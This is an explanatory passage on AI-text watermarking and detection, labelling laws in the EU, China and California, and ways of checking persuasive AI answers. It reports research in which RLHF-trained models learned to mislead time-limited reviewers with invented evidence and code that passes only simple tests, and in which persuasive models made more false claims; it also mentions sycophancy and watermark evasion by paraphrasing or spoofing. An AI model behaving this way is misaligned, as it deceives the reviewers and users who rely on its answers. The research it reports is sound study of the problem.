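4. The candidates meet in random pairs. The one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a random choice settles ties.
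5. The last candidate left becomes the next word.

A tournament of two rounds needs four candidates. Suppose the text so far is "The weather today is" and the software draws these:

| Candidate | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| warm | 1 | 0 |
| cold | 0 | 1 |
| mild | 1 | 1 |
| wet | 0 | 0 |

If "warm" is paired with "cold" and "mild" with "wet", "warm" and "mild" advance to the second round. There "mild" scores 1 and "warm" scores 0, so the model writes "mild".

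The scores change at the next word because the last four words are now different, so "mild" gets no lasting advantage. If every match has two competitors, each word is as likely to be chosen, averaged over all possible seeds, as it would be without the watermark. Google can also run matches with more competitors, which makes the watermark easier to detect but lowers text quality somewhat.

To check a text, the detector needs the key but not the model. It works out the seed at each position, looks up the scores of the words that are actually there, and takes the average:

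score = sum of all the words' scores in all rounds ÷ (number of words × number of rounds)

The watermarking key assigns each word scores of 0 or 1, and the watermarked model favors words that score 1s. People writing without the key choose 1s about half the time, so human text averages close to 0.5. If the average stays well above 0.5 over a few hundred words, the text probably came from the watermarked model.

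Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds. A literal 30-round tournament would need more than a billion candidates for every word, but the software can adjust the probabilities round by round instead. In their test on a small model, this made generating text take 0.57% longer.

### Why short or predictable passages carry little signal

The tournament can favour high scores only if it has different words to choose from. In the first round, if two competitors are different words, the winner scores 1 unless both score 0, which gives it a 3/4 chance. If both are the same word, its chance of scoring 1 stays at 1/2. Let *c* be the chance that two draws produce the same word. Then

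average first-round score = 1/2 + (1 − *c*)/4

Suppose the model gives "warm" a probability of 40%, "cold" 30%, "mild" 20% and "wet" 10%. Then *c* = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.3, and the average score is 0.675. After "the United States of", the model might give "America" 97% and three other words 1% each. Then *c* is about 0.94 and the average score is 0.515, which is hardly different from the average for human text.

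The next table extends these two cases to whole passages. It uses only the first round and assumes the detector wrongly flags at most 1% of human texts.

| Watermarked passage | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 20 words, with choices like the weather example | 17% |
| 200 words, with choices like the weather example | 99.7% |
| 200 words, with choices like "America" | 3% |

The real system does better than this because 30 rounds provide more evidence per word, although later rounds add less because each round uses up some of the available choice. No number of rounds helps if the model is certain of the next word, so a watermark is weak on one-line replies, famous quotations, and factual answers with only one natural wording.

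Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to predict the next word with more certainty, and that training on human feedback can have the same effect. Better models may therefore be harder to watermark, even for developers who want to.

### The test on 20 million replies

Before adopting the watermark, Google tested whether it made Gemini worse. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, and analysed about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

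The GPT-4o update showed that a thumbs-up does not prove an answer is good. But Google also had people compare marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side, and found no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities.

The live test measured only quality, so a watermark too faint to detect would also have passed. The evidence on detection comes from separate experiments with smaller, downloadable models. In those experiments, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than the best earlier watermark of the same kind in text of the same length.

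### Where Google uses it in 2026

By the time the paper came out in October 2024, Google was using SynthID to watermark Gemini's text for all users. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a newer watermark, calls SynthID's text watermark state of the art and uses it for comparison. When Google agreed in July 2026 to follow the EU's code on marking AI content, Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, cited SynthID and named Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners. SynthID is also Google's name for its image, audio and video watermarks, so these partnerships don't show that OpenAI, for example, marks ChatGPT's text.

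Checking text seems harder than checking pictures. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page, people can upload an image, video or audio clip to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI made it, but the page does not mention doing this with text. Since 2025, Google has offered a separate portal, *SynthID Detector*, that also covers text.

It is also unclear how much of the text from Google's models carries a watermark. In 2024 Google described text watermarking only for the Gemini app and website. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash through the API and found no sign of the watermark. That agreed with Google's account at the time, but the model tested is now old.

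Researchers can test whether a model watermarks its text without having the watermark key or the company's help. They send the model many carefully chosen prompts and look for the bias that a watermark leaves in its answers. A regulator could use a similar test to check a company's claim that it watermarks its text.

### Detectors that work without a watermark

A watermark identifies only text from models whose operators add one, and anyone can run an open-weight model without it. To identify unmarked text, people rely on detectors that look for differences between machine and human writing. Some developers train a classifier on many examples of both. Others run the text through a language model and measure how predictable each word is, since models tend to choose more predictable words than people do.

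These detectors need no cooperation from the company whose model wrote the text, but they do need regular retraining as models change. Dathathri and colleagues describe the detectors' performance as inconsistent, especially on kinds of text they were not trained on, and warn that they may wrongly flag writing by some groups, such as non-native speakers, more often than writing by others.

The best detectors of machine-made text have become much more accurate. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago compared three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on text of various genres and lengths. The commercial detectors did better, and one of them, Pangram, rarely missed machine text or flagged human text, even in passages of 50 words or fewer. It was the only detector that could keep its false positive rate, the share of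 human texts wrongly flagged, at or below 0.5% without getting worse at detecting machine text.

That is a strong result from researchers outside the company, but the machine text came from models available by mid-2025. A school using the detector in December 2026 would be running it on text from newer models and on its own students' writing.

Rewriting weakens both watermarks and detectors, although how much depends on the method and how heavily someone edits. The detector Pangram still worked well against the software that Jabarian and Imas used to disguise machine-made text. Dathathri and colleagues say that paraphrasing weakens their watermark but usually also changes the text considerably.

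Rewriting also makes it less clear what counts as machine-made text. If a student drafts an essay and a model polishes every sentence, or the other way round, a detector's score can't show whether the student broke the rules. The teacher first has to decide what help was allowed.

### How many accusations are right

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false accusations if few of the texts are machine-made. For example, a detector that catches 90% of machine-made essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones would probably make more false accusations than correct ones if fewer than 110 of 10,000 essays were machine-made.

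| | 1% machine-made | 20% machine-made |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made essays | 100 | 2,000 |
| Human essays | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| Machine-made essays flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| Human essays flagged | 99 | 80 |
| Share of accusations that are right | 48% | 96% |

In the first school, a student whose essay is flagged is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. In the second, a flag from the same program is right 24 times out of 25. A teacher who sees only the flag can't tell which situation applies, because nobody knows in advance how many students used a model.

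The number of honest students accused hardly differs, though, at 99 in one school and 80 in the other. A head teacher might feel comfortable with a detector whose accusations are right 96% of the time, but it would still wrongly accuse those 80 students.

Lowering the false positive rate to 0.5%, the limit that Pangram met, would reduce the number of honest students accused at the first school from 99 to about 50, and about 65% of the school's accusations would be right. A teacher can also look at other evidence, such as earlier drafts or the student's ability to discuss the essay. Running a second detector is less useful than it sounds, because programs that look for similar features tend to make the same mistakes.

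Watermarks have an important advantage here. The false positive rate of an ordinary detector is an estimate from samples of human writing, which may not resemble the essay in question. With a watermark, the rate follows from the fact that unmarked words score like coin flips. *TextSeal* uses this approach to test SynthID-Text, on the grounds that a false positive may amount to a wrongful accusation. It measures how far the total score *S* of *N* coin flips lies above what chance would produce:

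*Z* = (*S* − *N*μ₀) ÷ (σ₀√*N*)

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of a single score in unmarked text, both 0.5 for a fair coin. A typical 200-word passage from the weather example has 135 words that score 1, so *Z* = (135 − 100) ÷ 7.07, or 4.95. Fewer than one in a million unmarked passages of this length would score this high.

If the first school accused students only on evidence of about that strength, it could expect 0.01 false accusations among its 9,900 honest students. It would catch about 59 of the 100 machine-made essays if each was 200 words long and came unedited from a watermarked model. That is a big assumption, since a student can easily choose a model without a watermark. The calculation also ignores "spoofing", in which someone imitates a watermark on text the model didn't write. Dathathri and colleagues list spoofing among the attacks that researchers are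 still studying.

### Will detection become impossible?

If machine text keeps getting closer to human text, detectors will have less to work with. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any detector can do. They measured performance by the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text. This is called AUROC. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Their bound is

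AUROC ≤ 1/2 + *D* − *D*²/2

where *D* is the total variation distance between machine and human text. It is the largest possible gap between how often machine texts pass some test and how often human texts pass it. If *D* is 0.2, no detector can flag machine texts more than 20 percentage points more often than human ones.

The bound follows from this definition. A detector that wrongly flags a share *f* of human texts can catch at most a share *f* + *D* of machine texts, capped at 1. AUROC is the average catch rate over all values of *f* from 0 to 1, so averaging this upper limit gives the formula.

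| Distance *D* | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.5 |

The detector in the essay example catches 90% of machine texts and flags 1% of human ones, which is possible only if *D* is at least 0.89. Pangram's results imply that *D* was close to 1 for the passages that Jabarian and Imas tested. The bound is correct, but in 2025 it did not yet limit detectors much. Text that seems human to readers can still differ from human writing in ways that a program can measure, as Zhao and colleagues also found with GPT-5.

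The bound also does not show that *D* must shrink to zero. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, polite and consistent, which people often are not. A company has little commercial reason to make its model write exactly like the average person.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector can use many samples from the same source instead of judging a single short text. As long as the distance *D* isn't exactly zero, enough samples will reveal the difference. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/*D*², so halving *D* requires about four times as many.

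Suppose a punctuation habit appears in 55% of a model's comments and 45% of people's, so this feature alone gives a *D* of 0.1. Someone judging a single comment by this habit would be right 55% of the time, which is nearly useless. But if they had 101 comments from one account and checked whether most of them showed the habit, they would be right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 comments, more than 99.9% of the time.

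This assumes that the comments are independent and that the account posts either only machine-written text or only human-written text. Longer texts also help because they contain more sentences, but sentences in one essay resemble each other, so each adds less information than a separate sample would.

The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that detection will last longest where there is a lot of text to analyse. The network of fake news sites that Anthropic found in 2026 had published thousands of articles, whereas a teacher may have only one essay from each student. A watermark also partly avoids the bound, because whoever holds the key can run a test that marked text passes far more often than human text, even if the two read the same.

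### Signed metadata and logs

A company can also record a file's origin in metadata, a short statement of how the file was made, without hiding anything in the words. The company attaches the statement to the file and signs it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the company signed the statement and that nobody has changed the file since. Google and other companies use an industry standard for this called C2PA.

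A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a detector's score, and it works equally well for short and predictable text. But it is stored in the file's metadata, so it is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email. Metadata is therefore more useful for photographs and videos than for text. Missing metadata proves nothing about a text's origin, since most human writing has none.

A company can also log everything its model writes and compare suspicious texts with the log. This needs no hidden pattern, but the company has to store its users' conversations, which Dathathri and colleagues point out is a privacy problem.

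### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer generative AI systems, to mark audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and to give people a way to detect the mark. Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use the systems, must add a visible label to deep fakes and to some published text. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't count as deployers.

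The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. A provider must mark an AI-written summary but not a corrected spelling mistake or a translation. Computer code and very short outputs, such as single words, are also exempt. The marks have to be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible. This limit matters for text because a short answer may have no room for a reliable watermark.

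The duty to label text covers only what deployers publish to inform people about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. It doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the substance of the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must check the facts; a spellcheck or an edit by a second AI system isn't enough.

These rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The extra time did not apply to deployers' labels. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

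A provider can show that it complies with the law by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but providers must follow the law whether or not they sign. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that signed the section for providers.

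CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* reports that the code relies mainly on signed metadata and invisible watermarks, with logging as an option. An earlier draft was more explicit about the difficulty of marking text. According to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, it gave text as an example of content for which metadata and watermarks might both be unreliable, and suggested logs or similar records instead.

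A company that builds a product on another developer's model, such as a small firm selling a writing assistant, may rely on the marks that the developer adds, but it still has to show that its own product complies. If it can't find out whether text from the developer's API carries a watermark, it may have to add its own mark.

### China and California

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025, almost a year before the EU's duties. The Chinese measures require a visible label, for instance at the start or end of a chatbot's text, and hidden metadata identifying the provider. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must check the metadata and add their own notice, and they can mark a post as suspected AI content if they find traces of generation but no declaration.

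A user in China can ask the provider for a copy without the visible label. The provider may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, and must then keep a record for at least six months. The record makes it easier to trace who removed a label, but gives the provider a list of people who asked for unlabelled text.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) applies to providers with more than a million monthly visitors or users. It covers images, video and audio but not text, so a provider can comply without marking what its chatbot writes. According to National Law Review, providers must embed a hidden disclosure, let users add a visible one and offer a free detection tool. A provider that knows a licensee has left out the required disclosures must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

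| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2 August 2026 (2 December for marks from older systems) | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Who must act | Providers and deployers | Providers, platforms and users who post | Large providers |
| Is text covered? | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | No |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Set by existing laws, with no separate fine in the measures | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |

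A large company risks a far higher penalty in the EU than in California. One violation that lasted a whole year would cost about $1.8 million in California, while the EU's maximum for a company with €10 billion in turnover would be €300 million. Authorities may never impose that maximum, but the risk of it gives a company a much stronger reason to comply.

Platforms' duties also differ. China requires them to check for marks. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) notes that California's duties for large platforms begin on 1 January 2027. Under Article 50, a platform that only passes on other people's content has no labelling duty, though the Commission encourages it to preserve the marks. This may be a serious gap, because a mark does little for readers if the website where they see the text never checks for it.

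### Labels and truth

All these laws depend on people being willing to follow them. A scammer with an open-weight model can ignore every labelling rule, and readers who get used to labels may trust the scammer's unlabelled message more. The EU's exemption for reviewed text also tempts publishers to skip the review. An unlabelled article about public health should have been written or checked by a person, but readers can't tell whether the publisher checked it or just left off the label.

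Even with perfect compliance, marking would show only where a text came from, not whether it is true. If ChatGPT had watermarked all its output in 2023, Avianca's lawyers could have proved that a program wrote the Varghese decision, but someone would still have had to look up the case to learn whether it existed.

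## Checking answers that convince but may be wrong

Avianca's lawyers needed only a search to discover that something was wrong with the Varghese decision, but many answers are much harder to check. A model may defend a tax policy with thirty statistics, write a program that fails only on unusual inputs, or produce a proof that would take an expert months to read. People are then tempted to judge the answer by how convincing it is.

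### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it with one of 19 language models for two to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers told each model which position to argue for and which of eight strategies to use, such as telling stories or supplying facts. They measured persuasion by comparing participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

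Supplying facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than one point.

The researchers then used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score 466,769 factual claims from the conversations from 0 to 100, counting anything above 50 as accurate. Professional fact-checkers scored a sample of the same claims, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.84. That is good enough to compare large groups of claims, though the model could still be wrong about any one of them.

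Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but changes that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the facts strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. The table shows three other changes, in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
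| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Having a second model pick the reply it predicted would persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training a model on conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive, so the experiments don't support the idea that lies persuade better than the truth. The number of claims seems to matter more. In the combinations that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%. That is about 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

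### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

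| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Most of the debaters came back for two days of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The restriction cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

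In a final experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more.

Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. Their feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up" had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

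When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid, and few people would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot without payment.

Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, so a developer may be able to reduce false claims without making a model much less persuasive. There would still be many claims to check, and if each takes two minutes to look up, checking 37 takes over an hour. A model that gave its three strongest claims with sources would be easier to check, though people might learn less from it.

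### Training on approval

Developers use people's judgements to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model trained to predict people's ratings. Rewarding approval helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and it can also reinforce errors that the raters fail to notice.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two small models that are now old. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Reviewers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

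The researchers trained one version of the reading model using ratings of similar arguments and another using general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few ratings of programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled those reviewers tended to write.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
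|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct than before. In the first reading experiment, reviewers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. If the number of wrong answers stays the same and readers miss 65.1% of them instead of 41.0%, the harm increases by more than half.

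The reading model invented evidence before this training too, but afterwards its inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the reviewers' few tests. In one example, its program passed every test the reviewer tried but only 27% of the full set, while the earlier model's program passed 58%.

Three minutes is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens carefully, so the reviewers had to rely heavily on the model's argument. People without a time limit had determined the correct answers, so more time might well solve much of the problem. But ordinary users who rate chatbots often spend even less time than these reviewers.

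Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the models for correct answers. The models then got more answers right and misled reviewers far less often when they were wrong. A developer can do this only if it has a reliable way to check the answers.

### Help for reviewers

Researchers have tried several ways to help reviewers, such as splitting a task into smaller parts, generating more tests, having a model write a critique, or having two models debate. In 2024, Wen and colleagues noted that most of this work had not tested whether these methods helped reviewers catch subtle, misleading errors.

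AI critiques can help people find errors, as a small example from Castillo-Ramirez (2026) shows. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* describes how he used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in his own 2023 paper, where ChatGPT identified the theorem whose proof was wrong and explained the fault.

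Five correct flags out of five is encouraging, but with so few cases, the true share could be as low as 55%. Castillo-Ramirez also can't know how many mistakes the AI missed. His method works because a specific objection is much easier to check than a whole paper, and more useful than a general verdict. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee recounts that ChatGPT called one of OpenAI's new mathematical results "a serious hallucination". Unless ChatGPT also identifies the faulty step, a reader has two confident, conflicting answers and no specific objection to check.

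### What Lean can check

Mathematicians have a stronger check than critique. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a theorem and every step of its proof. Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier results and basic axioms. It rejects the proof if any step is invalid, no matter how well the accompanying paper reads. Authors can mark a gap with the word "sorry", so readers should check that none remain. Quartz (2026) reports that the ten proofs OpenAI released in August contained none.

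Lean checks the statement in the code, which may differ from the one in the paper. Suppose a paper claims to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famously hard problem, but the code mistakenly counts every odd number as prime. The proof then takes one line, because any even number *n* is 1 + (*n* − 1), and both are odd. Lean would accept this proof. Someone has to read the definitions to find the mistake, but that is usually far less work than checking a long proof.

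Something similar happened with OpenAI's solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI published it in September with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But Lean had not checked the argument in the paper, so the Lean proof gave readers no reason to trust that argument.

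Lean also can't check whether a result is new or worth having. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts how OpenAI staff claimed in 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. The model had instead found existing solutions that the owner of a website listing the problems had missed. Lean proofs of those solutions would have been valid, but the results would not have been new.

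### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

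The first errors were found within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one, which also invalidated a construction that the other two used. The company revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Lean is good at catching sign errors because the step after the error no longer follows.

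Accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae's November article credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems. If OpenAI is right, it published the manuscripts before it had finished checking them. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks it should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first.

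People have been much slower to confirm the results. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, found seven of interest, and noted that only one of them had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Readability is a separate problem. Lee writes that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop", while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he had seen were better at citing other people's work. An expert may be unable to check a proof because it is badly written, so fluency isn't always the difficulty with AI output.

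One manuscript claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry. In 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, a number theorist says the result has simplified his work, although he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof. The proof had not been reviewed by late November. If he relies on it and it is wrong, his own results may fail too, as the two dependent manuscripts did.

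Another manuscript claims a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeros of a function connected with prime numbers. The weaker version is that no zero has a real part above 7/8. 72news.ru also reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to obtain a proof of the full hypothesis, and that researchers have verified it. A second-hand news summary is weak evidence for such a large claim. If the full proof holds, the weaker statement must also be true, but that wouldn't show that OpenAI's argument for it is sound.

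Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. If the model often wrote confident but invalid proofs for those problems, readers would have more reason to doubt the proofs that nobody has checked yet.

### Ordering the checks

One way to rank checks is by how hard it is for a wrong but persuasive answer to pass. Good writing can strongly influence a person who judges by plausibility, but it doesn't affect whether the proof checker Lean accepts a proof.

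| Check, strongest first | What passing it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms | The statement may differ from the claim in the text |
| Running a test | The answer works in the cases tried | It may fail in other cases |
| Comparison with a source | The source supports the claim | The source may be wrong or incomplete |
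| Independent expert review | A qualified person looked for faults and found none | Experts miss things, especially when short of time |
| Plausibility | The answer sounds right to a reader | Almost anything |

The order assumes that people do each check well. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the reviewers ran a few simple tests, which were a weaker check than a careful reading by a good programmer would have been. Looking up a citation settles whether a court case exists, but a source is much weaker evidence about what will happen in the future.

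The checks also test different things, so passing a strong one doesn't make the others unnecessary. For example, it took people to discover that the Navier–Stokes paper didn't match its Lean proof. Expert review is often the only check on whether a result is important. But the model's argument can persuade reviewers too, so they have good reason to form their own view before they read it.

### A forecast with no cheap check

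Suppose a city council asks a model what would happen if it made buses free. The model predicts that car traffic will fall by 10% within two years. It reasons that the city has 100,000 bus trips and 400,000 car trips a day, that free fares will increase bus trips by 40%, and that each new bus trip will replace a car trip. The numbers are invented for this example, but the problem is typical because nobody can check the conclusion before the council has to vote.

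Formal proof is of little use here. A program could confirm that 40,000 is 10% of 400,000, but this would not establish any facts about buses.

The council can compare the assumptions with sources. City records should show how many trips people make. Surveys from places with free buses may show how many of the new passengers used to drive. If only a quarter did and the rest had walked, cycled or stayed at home, the same calculation gives

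fall in car trips = 40,000 × 0.25 ÷ 400,000 = 2.5%

The forecast depends mostly on this assumption, which could easily get only half a sentence in a fluent answer. The council should therefore ask the model to list its assumptions separately and mark the ones that affect the result most.

The council could test the model by asking it to forecast the effect of free buses in another city where the result is already known, though that result may have been in the model's training data. The council could also make buses free in a few randomly chosen districts and count the cars there. This would test the policy directly, although a six-month trial can't show whether people will sell their cars after two years.

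For expert review, the council could ask several transport researchers for their own estimates before showing them the model's. If they all say 2% to 4%, the model's 10% needs a good justification. If they disagree widely, the council learns that the effect is uncertain, which the model's single figure didn't show.

The council can also keep a record of the model's forecasts. If the model gives a probability *p* that something will happen, a common way to score it afterwards is

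score = (*p* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. One result shows very little, but a hundred can show whether the model does better than 50% guesses. Forecasts about next month's bus use would build up a record quickly, but a model that is good at those may still be bad at predicting what happens in two years.

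None of this can establish that traffic will fall by 10%. If the council has to vote anyway, it can choose a reversible version, such as free fares for a year, and decide in advance how large a fall in traffic would justify keeping them.
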